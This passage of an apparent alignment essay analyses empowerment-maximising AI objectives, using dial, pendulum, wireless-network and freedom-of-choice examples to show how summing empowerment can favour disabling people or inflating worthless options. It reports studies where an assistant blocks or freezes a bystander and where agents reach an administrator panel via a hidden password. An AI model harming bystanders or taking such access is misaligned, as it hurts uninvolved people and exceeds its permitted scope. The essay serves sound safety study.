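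At larger values of β, which measures decision quality, each additional unit adds about 1.44 bits to the power a person gets from her best menu. Heitzig and Potham don't estimate how much compute it takes to raise β by one unit. If each doubling of compute raised β by the same amount, her power in bits would grow only with the logarithm of compute.

Presenting options as a series of simple questions can make up for weaker decisions. Suppose the person with β = 3 answers nine yes-or-no questions in a row, each as reliably as she picks from a menu of two. She can then select among 512 outcomes, and her power is 9 × 0.86, or about 7.7 bits if we ignore the delay. That is more than the person with β = 6 gets from the best single menu.

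### Measurements on language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the influence of AI agents that act by reading and writing text. They used effective empowerment, as Yang and colleagues did for the user and the bystander, and trained an estimator to infer it from records of the agents' behaviour. In small puzzles where they could also calculate it directly, the estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the calculated values, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Effective empowerment depends on what an agent does, so better decisions can raise it even if the available actions stay the same.

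Agents scored much higher when they reasoned in writing before each move. In a grid puzzle with movable boxes, they averaged 0.19 bits with written reasoning and 0.01 without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between three rods, the figures were 0.29 and 0.09. Letting the agents see their three previous steps raised the Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. When Song and colleagues made the puzzles harder by adding boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller fraction of the theoretical maximum.

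Larger models did not always score higher. In the puzzles, the scores of two model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, showed no clear trend with size. In a simulated airline's customer service, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74. Each version is about 4.6 times the size of the one before, but the first increase added 0.12 and the second only 0.03. This suggests diminishing returns, though three models from one family are thin evidence.

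The order reversed in a simulated shop, where all three Qwen models failed at least 93% of the tasks. The smaller models made up invalid commands and received varied error messages, which the estimator counted as influence. In a separate test on copies of real websites, a Qwen model scored high on a forum despite doing poorly at its tasks, because it went to external sites in 40% of its attempts.

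Song and colleagues also studied access by changing a shop's website so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use the administrator's panel. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember one previous step, and never without that memory. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (Negative values are an artefact of the estimation method.) A password can therefore enlarge an option space much as a new tool does, by giving access to a panel of controls.

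The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents could do. Effective empowerment also leaves out whatever an agent could do but never does, which the sum rule would count. More recent work moves closer to capacity by looking at whole skills instead of single actions. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) uses estimates from single recorded actions mainly as baselines for a skill-based method. Ji and colleagues' estimates in Crafter are also based on skills and approximate a lower bound on the maximum, but their agent learned by trial and error and did not use a language model.

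### Ten thousand software agents

An organisation can direct far more software agents than it could hire people. Suppose a company's owner runs 10,000 agents, each making one yes-or-no decision per hour about a different matter. Her empowerment score depends on whether the agents' decisions count as her actions.

If the AI system treats the owner's agents as part of her body, like fingers, it assumes she could choose any combination of their decisions. Her empowerment is then 10,000 bits per hour, and another 10,000 agents would add 10,000 more, provided they act on different things. If the system counts only what she does herself, her empowerment is again limited by the instructions she can give. If she picks one of 1,024 possible instructions each hour, she has at most 10 bits per hour, however many agents carry it out.

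The definition of empowerment does not specify whether a person's tools count as part of her. If the agents count as part of their owner and she can always rent more at the same price, each extra dollar adds the same amount to her empowerment. An owner who could run agents slightly more cheaply than anyone else would then be in Ada's position, and the sum rule would give her the whole budget.

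## When one agent's options reduce another's

In the examples so far, Ben loses out because the AI system gives a resource to Ada instead of him. People can also reduce each other's options directly, by acting on the same things. Suppose a rod connects the pointers on Ada's and Ben's dials, so that every push moves both pointers. Ada can push as hard as before, but where her pointer ends up now depends partly on Ben. She suffers interference, the loss of empowerment when another agent's actions disturb the outcomes one is trying to control. The sum rule can then favour disabling Ben's controls, even if nobody else has any use for them.

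### Other people's actions as noise

Shah and colleagues describe a group of agents as an interference channel, a model from information theory that also fits radio links on the same frequency. Each agent sends a signal to its own future state through its actions, and everyone else's actions reach that state as noise. If Ada and Ben both have a gain of 1 and the jitter on each dial has a variance of 1, their empowerment is

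Ada's bits = ½ log₂ [ 1 + P₁ / (1 + P₂) ]

Ben's bits = ½ log₂ [ 1 + P₂ / (1 + P₁) ]

where P₁ is the power of Ada's pushes and P₂ the power of Ben's. Without the rod, the jitter would be the only noise on Ada's dial, and she would have ½ log₂(1 + P₁) bits. The rod adds all of Ben's power to that noise.

A robot or an animal can usually act in several independent directions, so it also has to decide how to divide its power among them. The best division depends on which directions the other agents are adding noise to. Shah and colleagues let each agent in turn divide its power by water-filling, treating the others' current choices as fixed, and repeat this until no agent can gain by changing its own division alone (a Nash equilibrium). As with the empowerment of a single agent, each agent uses these patterns of action only to score its situation. It then takes the action that most increases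 its score at the next moment, assuming the others do nothing in the meantime.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Shah and colleagues tested this in a simulation of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge and an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent controls one motor, and its empowerment measures how much it can influence the angle of its own pendulum 1.3 seconds later. Agents that seek empowerment tend to raise a pendulum, because near the top a small push can decide which way it falls. The researchers varied the maximum torque (turning force) of each motor and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright.

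When one motor was much stronger, its agent usually got its pendulum upright and kept it there, while the tendon held the weaker pendulum back. When the motors were similarly strong, both pendulums could rise together. Shah and colleagues call this cooperation, although each agent was pursuing only its own empowerment. Both agents then had high empowerment, but generally less than an agent that dominated a much weaker partner. With a torque limit below about 0.5 in the simulation's units, neither agent got its pendulum upright.

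In another version, the agent on the right maximised the empowerment of the agent on the left. The left pendulum then reached the top at many torque limits that would otherwise have been too low, and this range of limits widened as the right motor became stronger. A strong neighbour can therefore reduce or increase a weaker agent's options, depending on the neighbour's goal.

The researchers also simulated flocks in which each agent steers itself but tends to align with its neighbours. When 125 agents each maximised their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and on average had much more control over their headings than agents in an ordinary flock. When 99 agents instead maximised the empowerment of a single leader, the leader's empowerment rose, but the others lost freedom of direction. They lined up with one another, and the leader moved against them.

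### The sum rule with connected dials

None of these agents maximises a sum, but their formula can be used to work out what a system following the sum rule would do with Ada and Ben. Suppose the system can limit either person's power or cut it off entirely, but cannot transfer power from one to the other.

| Ada's power | Ben's power | Ada's bits, both active | Ben's bits, both active | Total, both active | Total, only Ada active |
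|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.84 | 0.01 | 2.84 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

When Ada has a power of 100 and Ben has a power of 1, Ben has almost no control over his pointer, because Ada's pushes are much stronger than his. His pushes still double the noise on her dial. If the system cuts off his power, he loses about 0.007 bits of empowerment and she gains about 0.49, so the system disables him. This resembles the strong pendulum holding down the weak one, except that Ada does nothing to cause it.

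When Ada and Ben each have a power of 100 and both are active, each has half a bit of empowerment. Disabling either one raises the other's empowerment to 3.33 bits, or about ten distinguishable positions of the pointer. The sum rule therefore requires the system to disable one of them, but it doesn't determine which. If Ben's power were 99, the total would be 3.329 bits with only Ada active and 3.322 bits with only Ben active, so Ben would lose all control because of a difference of 0.007 bits.

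An agent can be an empowerment monster in this situation without being unusually good at turning resources into options and without receiving anything. Ada's power stays at 100, and Ben's is lost without anyone gaining it.

This result does not hold when both people are very weak. The system leaves two equally strong people active as long as each one's power is below about 1.62 times the jitter, because most of the noise on each dial then comes from the jitter rather than the other person. Once the stronger person's power exceeds that threshold, the system disables the weaker one, however weak they are.

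The effect is larger in a crowd. If a thousand people with a power of 100 all push on connected dials, each has about 0.0007 bits of empowerment, and together they have 0.72 bits. Disabling 999 of them would raise the total to 3.33 bits. Each of the 999 would lose almost nothing by this measure, because the crowd had already taken away nearly all of their control. This conflict exists before the AI system does anything, and people would still have almost no control under a rule that kept everyone active.

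### Why limiting both people does not help

The system will not compromise by limiting both people to, say, half their power. This follows from research on wireless networks, because the total data rate of radio links that interfere with one another follows the same formula. In *Optimality of binary power-control in a single cell via majorization*, Inaltekin and Hanly (2011) studied phones that transmit to one base station, which decodes each signal while treating the others as noise. They proved that the total data rate is highest when every phone is either at full power or off, and that the phones left on are those with the best connections. For two equally good connections, they found the same threshold as above, which is exactly (1 + √5)/2, the golden ratio.

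The proof holds combined power constant and examines how total empowerment depends on the way that power is divided. Suppose Ada and Ben have 100 units between them. Total empowerment is 0.99 bits if they split the power 50 and 50, 1.67 if they split it 90 and 10, and 3.33 if one of them has it all. Moving power from the weaker person to the stronger one strengthens the stronger person's signal and also reduces the noise in it. Each unit is therefore worth more to that person than the one before, even though the formula contains a logarithm. These increasing returns, which come from interference, lead the sum rule to give everything to one person.

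With more than two phones, the best group can be more than one phone but fewer than all of them. But when Inaltekin and Hanly simulated cells with about 80 and about 400 phones, the best group was usually either a single phone or all of them. They also proved that if the strongest phone's signal exceeds about 1.72 times the noise, the highest total comes from that phone alone, no matter how many others there are.

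A base station receives every signal, so interference there is complete, but people often interfere with each other only partly. Ul Hassan, Yuen and colleagues (2014), in *Power Control for Sum Rate Maximization on Interference Channels*, review proofs that cover any amount of interference between two links. If each link has its own power limit, the highest total rate always comes from running both at full power or running only one.

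The best of these options depends on how much power spills over. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a power of 100, and the rod is replaced by a looser connection that passes on only part of each push. If it passes on 1% of the power, their total is 5.67 bits with both active, compared with 3.33 bits if only one is. The two totals are equal at a spillover of about 10%, and above that the system disables someone. This threshold is about 33% with powers of 10, and 1% with powers of 10,000. The more powerful people are, the less interference it takes for the sum rule to favour a single winner.

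Larger networks allow compromises in which people transmit at partial power. *The Extremal GDoF Gain of Optimal versus Binary Power Control* (2022) compares the best possible total with the best total on/off control can achieve when signals are very strong. The ratio between them can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of links, so partial power can be much better than on/off control when many people interfere with each other in complicated ways.

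Ul Hassan and colleagues also consider two links that draw on one power supply, which is closer to an AI system dividing a resource. Under their criterion, the links can share the supply when there is little interference, but with complete interference the stronger link gets all of it, whatever the budget. Ben received 4 of 8.9 units when Ada had a gain of 10, he had a gain of 1 and their dials were separate. If a rod connects the dials, he receives none.

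Under these conditions, guaranteeing one agent a minimum can greatly reduce another's empowerment. Ul Hassan and colleagues review another proof, which shows that the best arrangement for two links with guaranteed data rates either runs both at full power or gives one just enough power to reach its minimum. If Ada and Ben each have up to 100 units of power and the system guarantees Ben 0.1 bits, he needs about 15 units to overcome Ada's noise. His pushes then reduce her empowerment from 3.33 bits to 1.43.

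### Taking turns

Ada and Ben would lose much less by taking turns. Suppose the limit of 100 applies to each person's average power, so that each can save power while waiting and act half the time with a power of 200. Each then has 1.91 bits, and the total is 3.83, compared with 3.33 if one of them is disabled and 0.99 if both act at once. Under the sum rule, taking turns would then be the best of the three options, and neither person would become a monster.

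Zhao and Pottie (2011), in *Optimal Spectrum Management in Multiuser Interference Channels*, prove a more general result for users who share a band of radio frequencies. Two users can divide the band so that both do at least as well as when each transmits across all of it, provided that, per unit of power transmitted, the other user's signal is at least half as strong at each receiver as the intended one. This holds whatever the two users' powers, and the division doesn't harm anyone else using the band. The paper treats dividing time as equivalent to dividing the band.

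Ada and Ben need not divide the time equally. If Ada's average power is 100 and Ben's is 1, their total empowerment is highest when Ben gets about 1% of the time. He then has only 0.03 bits of empowerment, but that is more than four times what he has when both act at once.

Turns help less when people can't save power for later. If neither Ada nor Ben can ever push with a power above 100, taking equal turns gives each of them 1.66 bits, for a total of 3.33. Permanently disabling one of them gives the same total, so the two options tie under the sum rule. If Ben's limit is 99, disabling him scores higher than taking equal turns. People also can't take turns at decisions that happen only once, such as where to build a road.

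### What the others are doing

The calculation with connected dials assumes that Ada and Ben both push at random with all their power. This behaviour achieves channel capacity for each of them, and in Shah and colleagues' model it is also the noise that the others face. People seldom use their controls like that. Two people with separate thermostats in one large room may interfere with each other, but neither keeps changing the setting at random.

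If the system instead scores each person as if the other were doing nothing, Ada and Ben have 3.33 bits each, and it has no reason to disable either. The system could also score them by predicting how they will actually behave. If each can push with a power of 100 but uses only 1 on average, each has 2.84 bits. Disabling Ben would remove all 2.84 of his bits and give Ada only 0.49 more, so the system leaves them both alone. A monster therefore arises among equals only if the system expects them to interfere with each other a great deal.

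If we assume that others do nothing, Ada gets a full score even if Ben could take away her control whenever he wanted. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2023) measure this kind of dependence by how much one agent could reduce another's reward by acting against it for a single step. They give the example of an assembly line, which produces more than people working separately but stops if any one worker fails.

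In one of Li and Dennis's games, two agents earn 3 points each if both choose the first option, but either agent could then reduce the other's reward to zero. A safer option guarantees 2 points. An agent that cares only about reward chooses the first option, which gives the other agent 3 points' worth of power over it. Li and Dennis subtract this power, multiplied by a weight λ, from the agent's score, whereas the sum rule has no such term. The risky option is then worth 3 − 3λ and the safe one 2, so the agent prefers the safe option when λ exceeds one third.

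### Contests with a fixed total

Sometimes one person can gain only what another loses. Game theorists call these situations constant-sum games, because the players' rewards always add up to the same number. A player's POWER (capitalised to distinguish it from the everyday word) is the highest reward they could expect, averaged over the goals they might have and given how everyone else plays. In 2021, in a project supervised by the AI researcher Alex Turner, Stavrianos proved that the players' POWER in a constant-sum game adds up to at least the constant total of their rewards, and equals that total only at a Nash equilibrium (*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*).

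Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is currently off. The person upstairs wants it on, the person downstairs wants it off, and whoever gets their way receives one point. If both are certain not to touch their switches, the person upstairs could win by flipping hers, and the person downstairs wins by doing nothing. So each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although there is only one point to win. If both flip their switches at random, which is the equilibrium, each wins half the time whatever they do, and the total falls to 1.

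The total is larger away from equilibrium because a player's mistake counts twice, once because the player could correct it and once because the opponent could exploit it. As players improve, they leave one another fewer openings, and one player's gain in POWER increasingly has to come from another's loss. Stavrianos calls this power-scarcity. A commenter objected that, by this definition, total power is greater the worse everyone plays. Defenders of the definition replied that poor play does give others more opportunities. Even so, an AI system that maximised total POWER in a contest would have a reason to keep people playing badly, and at equilibrium it would have no reason to prefer an even division of POWER to an uneven one.

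Little about empowerment in bits follows from the theorem. At the random equilibrium of the staircase game, each person has 0 bits of empowerment but a POWER of one half. The theorem also covers only games in which each player acts once, and it assumes complete conflict, which is rare in ordinary life. Stavrianos suspects that people with identical aims can all have as much POWER as possible at once, and that most situations lie between complete conflict and identical aims.

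### An assistant that blocks the corridor

An AI assistant can take away someone's options even when people have no conflict with each other. Yang and colleagues designed their simulations so that the user and the bystander had no reason to compete. Each earned a separate reward for reaching a goal, and both could stand on the same goal square. The user and bystander each followed the shortest route they could find. The assistant learned by trial and error how to increase the user's empowerment, without knowing either person's goal.

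The first version of *When Empowerment Disempowers*, from November 2025, describes four grids in detail. In one, boxes confine the user to a corner. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which frees the user but blocks the bystander's way out of a corridor. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. Because the bystander's empowerment doesn't count, the assistant has no reason to pull the box back.

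The harm also occurred when the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, and when it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In the fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with three other measures of the user's options, such as the number of squares within reach, and the bystander lost influence every time.

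The 110 layouts mentioned earlier are versions of the first grid with the key and the goal in different positions. In the four where the bystander wasn't harmed, the goal was in the corridor, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box into place. Yang and colleagues later tested 400 randomly generated layouts, and the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of them, depending on the test. These figures don't indicate how often such harm would occur elsewhere, because the program that generated the layouts always placed the user where boxes could trap them. The researchers acknowledge that the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a corridor one person wide.

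They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. They compare the assistant with a reference assistant and add up the losses from moves that help the user but harm the bystander. Suppose the assistant makes two more such moves than the reference, and each reduces the bystander's long-run empowerment by at least 0.5 bits. If everything else it does differently gives the bystander at most 0.3 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.7 bits overall. Applying the theorem still requires observing or predicting how often the assistant makes these moves.

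Yang and colleagues expected that adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective would not solve the problem. It worked better than they predicted, helping the bystander in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm. The user's reward fell, but in the layout they show in detail, both people still did significantly better than with an assistant that acted at random.

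This is evidence in favour of summing. Much of the harm in these grids, such as that caused by the box in the corridor, was unnecessary, and an assistant that counts both people's empowerment has a reason to avoid it.

The experiment could not have produced an empowerment monster, however, because the scoring limited each person to 2 bits, whatever the assistant did. The program estimates how much a person's next move reveals about their position several steps later, if everyone moves at random in the meantime. That figure cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible moves, which is 2 bits for the four directions open to each person.

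A test could reveal a monster only if it gave the two people unequal abilities. The user might be able to push boxes, or take several steps for each step the bystander takes. The program would also have to score whole sequences of actions and the positions of the boxes. If opening a room full of boxes blocked the bystander's corridor, the user might then gain more bits than the bystander lost, and an assistant trained to maximise the sum would learn to block the corridor.

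## Options that raise the count but have no value

A user who gains access to a room full of boxes gains many bits of empowerment because she can arrange the boxes in many ways, even if she doesn't care about any of the arrangements. Empowerment counts every outcome that a person can bring about and that the AI system can distinguish from the others, whether or not anyone has a reason to want it. Inflation is a rise in a person's measured empowerment that gives her nothing she has reason to want.

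Suppose an AI system can either give Ada a panel of 100 independent lights or give Ben a medicine he will die without. The panel can show 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so it gives Ada 100 bits of empowerment. The medicine gives Ben 1 bit, because he can take it and live or refuse it and die. The sum rule therefore favours the panel by 99 bits.

Ben's score is this low only because the system considers nothing except whether he survives. Over a year, survival would also preserve everything else he can do. If that comes to 40 bits, the medicine is worth about 40 bits, still less than the panel. A longer horizon doesn't raise the score of a single injection that relieves his pain without changing what he can do. The injection is still worth 1 bit, provided the system registers pain.

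### How finely the system describes the world

Suppose Ada can put a cup down anywhere on a table one metre square, to the nearest millimetre. A system that divides the table into ten-centimetre squares counts 100 places for the cup, or 6.6 bits. With one-centimetre squares it counts 10,000 places, or 13.3 bits, and with one-millimetre squares a million, or 19.9 bits, although Ada's life is the same in all three cases.

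A finer description never lowers anyone's empowerment, because whoever knows which small square the cup is in also knows which large square it is in, and so learns at least as much about what Ada did. But extra detail raises her empowerment only if she can control that detail. Recording the cup's position to a thousandth of a millimetre would add little, because her hand isn't that steady.

Takahashi and Hayashi advise comparing systems at the same resolution. This makes scores comparable, but someone still has to choose the resolution, and that choice can decide who gets the resource. Suppose the AI system can provide either Ada's table or a choice of 500 jobs for Ben, which is worth about 9 bits. The sum rule favours the jobs with ten-centimetre squares but the table with one-centimetre squares. Heitzig and Potham say that independent critics should examine the granularity of the system's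 world model, among other things, because a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking".

Sensors raise the same problem. If the system watches Ben through a camera, and the injection relieves his pain without changing how he behaves, the recordings are the same with or without it. The injection then scores 0 bits, while the panel of lights still scores 100. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the person, the AI system and any observer can all see the full state of the world.

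### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists ran into the problem of worthless options when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for deciding which of two menus of options offers more freedom. The first is that all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them leaves any choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option that both contain, does not change which menu offers more freedom. Each axiom looks plausible, but the only rule that satisfies all three is what Pattanaik and Xu call "the naive principle of simply counting the number of available options".

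Ways of getting to work illustrate this. Someone who can only take the train has as much freedom as someone who can only walk. Adding the bus to both menus keeps them equal, so train-or-bus offers as much freedom as walk-or-bus. Likewise, the bus alone equals a bicycle alone, and adding walking to both makes walk-or-bus equal to walk-or-bicycle. Train-or-bus therefore equals walk-or-bicycle, although the two menus share no options. Repeating these steps makes all menus of the same size equal, and the axiom about two options ranks larger menus above smaller ones.

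For reliable options, empowerment ranks one person's menus in this order, because the logarithm rises whenever the count does. But the axioms don't support the sum rule. They imply that ten options offer more freedom than nine, but not how much more, so they give no basis for adding Ada's freedom to Ben's.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, the economist Foster (2010) weakened the axioms to find out which one is responsible for the result. If the axioms require only that a second option not reduce freedom, the only new possibility is a ranking in which all menus are equal. If adding an option to both menus must preserve their order but removing one need not, the ranking may also count options only up to some number, after which further options add nothing. None of these rankings depends on the quality of the options. Foster traces this to the axiom that all single-option menus offer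 the same freedom, whether the one option is wonderful or dreadful.

Foster concludes that counting options makes sense when only their number is known, but is hard to defend once information about people's preferences is available. An assistant that maximises empowerment deliberately works without that information. The approach is attractive mainly because the assistant doesn't have to guess what anyone wants, but this is also why it can't recognise a worthless option.

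### Near-duplicates

Counting also goes wrong when options are almost the same. Suppose one commuter can only take the train and another can only take a blue bus. By the axioms, they have equal freedom. Now a red bus starts to serve both. The first commuter can choose between train and bus, while the second can choose only the colour of the bus, but by the axioms they are still equally free. This is a reason to doubt the half of the third axiom that says adding the same option to two menus cannot reverse their order, which Foster regards as fundamental to the notion of freedom.

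Empowerment counts options, such as flipping either of two switches for one lamp, as one if they lead to the same recorded outcome. It still counts red and blue buses separately, because they are easy to tell apart. If the bus company painted its fleet in 100 colours and let passengers pick, a choice between train and bus would grow from 1 bit to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The panel of lights raises the total even more, because each near-duplicate is a separate switch that adds its own bit, rather than another item on a single menu.

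Foster mentions a 1993 proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to measure how much options differ from one another instead of counting them. This would solve the problem with the buses, but it requires a measure of difference, and by some measures a panel with every light on is very different from one with every light off.

### Whether the value of options should matter

In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Sen (1987) argued for judging freedom by people's actual ability to do and be things that are valuable, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one of them is disabled, they may not have the same ability to get around. Empowerment can capture this difference because it measures what a person can bring about, not what she owns. But unlike Sen's approach, it doesn't depend on whether those outcomes are valuable. Combining a person's different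 abilities into one measure requires weights, and Sen considers the choice of weights "inescapably evaluational", so even giving every outcome the same weight is a judgement about value.

Sen rejects the view in standard economic theory that only a person's best option matters, so that a shopper would be equally well off if everything except her preferred purchase disappeared from the shops. He gives the example of fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten, and declining that meal is part of what makes it a fast. An option can therefore have value even if nobody takes it, but it has to be the right kind of option, since a starving person who can rearrange 100 lights is still not fasting.

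It is difficult to combine the number of options with their quality in one ranking. Foster considers averaging the number of options on a menu with a score for its best option, which is the number of alternatives it beats or ties with. Suppose one menu has three options and a best score of 7, and another has four options and a best score of 5. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first menu offers more freedom by this measure. If both menus gain the same new option with a score of 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5, and the order reverses. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* identifies a more general problem with using preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom. The combined ranking is fully transitive only if the person's preferences already agree with the ranking by freedom.

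Another approach is to consider several sets of preferences that the person might turn out to have. A menu offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good under each set. *Notes on Effective Freedom* gives an example in which this method can rank menus even though the preferences strongly disagree. If all the preferences are indifferent between the patterns of lights, the panel adds nothing. But the result depends on which preferences are included. Foster shows that if we include every logically possible preference, and then rank menus by how many options they effectively contain, the method reduces to Pattanaik and Xu's count. Each pattern of lights then counts as an option again, because some possible preference favours it.

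Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without regard to the value of particular options, most fully in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom is valuable partly because we don't know which options we will have reason to want. If the measure already weighted options by their value, the claim that more freedom is better would lose most of its content. Our uncertainty about which options will matter is a good reason for an AI system not to discard options merely because they look useless today, but a much weaker reason to give Ada the panel. Even if one of her light patterns might matter some day, it is hard to see why each doubling of their number should count as much as Ben's survival.

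### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make the worry about worthless options precise by connecting empowerment to capability-based power, which counts the goals a person could attain. They relate the two using a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the average number of bits that an observer learns about a person's goal by watching everything that happens, without knowing the goal beforehand.

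These quantities form a chain in which each is at least as large as the one before:

1. a minimum that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate from the person's capability-based power,
2. goal revelation,
3. the information that her actual behaviour carries into the course of events,
4. her empowerment.

The lowest link holds because an observer can guess the person's goal from the outcome, and will usually be right if she usually attains whichever goal she pursues. This assumes that no two goals can be satisfied together and that the observer initially considers all goals equally likely. The next link holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. The last holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of behaving, and her actual behaviour is one of them. A person who is certain to reach whichever of four rooms she wants to enter therefore reveals 2 bits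 about her goal, and must have at least 2 bits of empowerment.

A person can have empowerment without getting what she wants. Consider a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee, which dispenses the right drink 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. The result reveals 0.9 bits about what the customer wanted. If someone swaps the wires without telling her, each button produces the other drink, and her chance of getting the right one falls from 90% to zero. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about what she wanted, and her empowerment is still 0.9 bits, because each button still has its own distinct effect.

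### The switches and the doors

In Proposition 2, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how far empowerment can depart from what people want. A person stands in a central hall that leads to several rooms, and each of her possible goals is to enter a particular room. The hall also contains the board of switches described earlier, on which she can flip one switch per step. The AI system must either open the doors and freeze the switches, or let the switches work and keep the doors shut.

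With four rooms, seven switches and three steps, the working switches give her 9 bits. With the doors open, she can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall, which makes 13 possible sequences of events, or 3.7 bits. A system that maximises her empowerment therefore locks her in with the switches, where she can attain none of her goals, even though she could have attained any of them for certain with the doors open. The system would still choose the switches if it counted only final states, because the switches would then give 6 bits and the doors 2.3.

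Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches win whenever there is at least one more switch than there are rooms, whatever the number of steps. Adding switches or steps increases the margin without limit. They also consider the reply that she might use the lights to signal which room she wants to enter. With four possible goals, such a signal could carry at most 2 bits, so it would account for only a small part of the 9 bits.

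The proposition concerns one person, but the sum rule extends the problem to others. Suppose Ada has the board of seven switches, which she has no use for, and Ben is locked in a hall with nothing to do. Opening Ben's doors would raise the total by 3.7 bits. Expanding Ada's board to 31 switches would raise it by 6 bits, because each of her three steps would then contribute 5 bits instead of 3. The system would therefore expand the board and leave Ben locked in, which makes Ada an empowerment monster.

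Proposition 2 shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that it has many opportunities to occur in ordinary environments, because people's goals are few and coarse. For example, we care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

The simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, which gave the moderate rank correlation reported earlier, also recorded how often the same state scored highest on different measures. Each environment had 50 states, and each state offered eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, and goal revelation 0.497. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. For goal revelation and the minimum calculated from capability-based power, the top state was the same in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would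 have the same top state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip.

When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. The state with the highest goal revelation had, on average, more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment. The measures agreed less in larger environments, where the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Even the largest of these environments is tiny compared with a real household. More importantly, the simulations contained no worthless options, so they show only how well the measures agree when the problem behind Proposition 2 is absent.

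### Counting goals instead

The obvious reply is to count attainable goals instead of distinguishable outcomes, as capability-based power does. This gives the right answer in the hall if the list of possible goals, called the goal family, contains the right things. The table shows how the answer changes with the list. It assumes that the person makes no mistakes, and it ignores delay. The shorter list contains only the five places she could be, including the hall. The longer list adds a goal for each of the 128 patterns of the seven lights.

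| Arrangement | Empowerment | Power with 5 goals | Power with 133 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working switches, locked doors | 9.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Open doors, frozen switches | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

With the shorter list, the system opens the doors. With the longer one, it locks them again, because she can produce 64 of the patterns within three steps. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require only that every state of the world satisfies at least one goal, so they allow both lists. They also allow a list whose only goal is that something happens, which would give everyone 0 bits.

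Under one of their axioms, adding a goal that a person has no chance of attaining leaves her power unchanged. Adding the light patterns to the list therefore raises the score of anyone with a working panel, but not of someone without lights. Another axiom requires power to add up across independent parts of a person's life when the list contains every combination of the goals for those parts. If "on" and "off" are goals for each of Ada's 100 lights and the list includes all the combinations, her panel is worth 100 bits again.

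Removing the light patterns from the list would still leave the medicine with too little weight. Heitzig and Potham also require that a person's power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on which goals they are. This resembles the axiom about single-option menus and has a similar effect. Suppose the list distinguishes only between being alive and dead, and between a room bright enough to read in and one dark enough to sleep in. The medicine and a single lamp are then worth 1 bit each. To make the medicine count for more, the system must look further ahead, to the many goals Ben could attain only if he survived, or someone must weight the goals differently.

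Heitzig and Potham mention that the system could weight goals by learning which ones a person probably has and counting those more heavily. This partly returns to inferring what people want. It would also weight goals by how likely a person is to have them rather than by how important they are, so breathing could get little weight because most people seldom think about it.

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have, which would require no data about any particular person. A list made this way would probably leave out most patterns of lights, but it might also leave out the goals of people with unusual interests. A stage-lighting designer may care about thousands of patterns that look interchangeable to everyone else. Whoever draws up the list has to decide whether to include her patterns, and whether they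 should then count for a neighbour who has the same panel and never looks at it.

A list can also contain goals that are too easy. Suppose someone adds 1,000 goals that are already satisfied, such as the sky being above the ground. The person in the hall would then have 1,005 attainable goals instead of 5 with the doors open, and 1,001 instead of 1 with the doors locked. Her power would be about 9.97 bits in both cases, so locking the doors would hardly change the measure.

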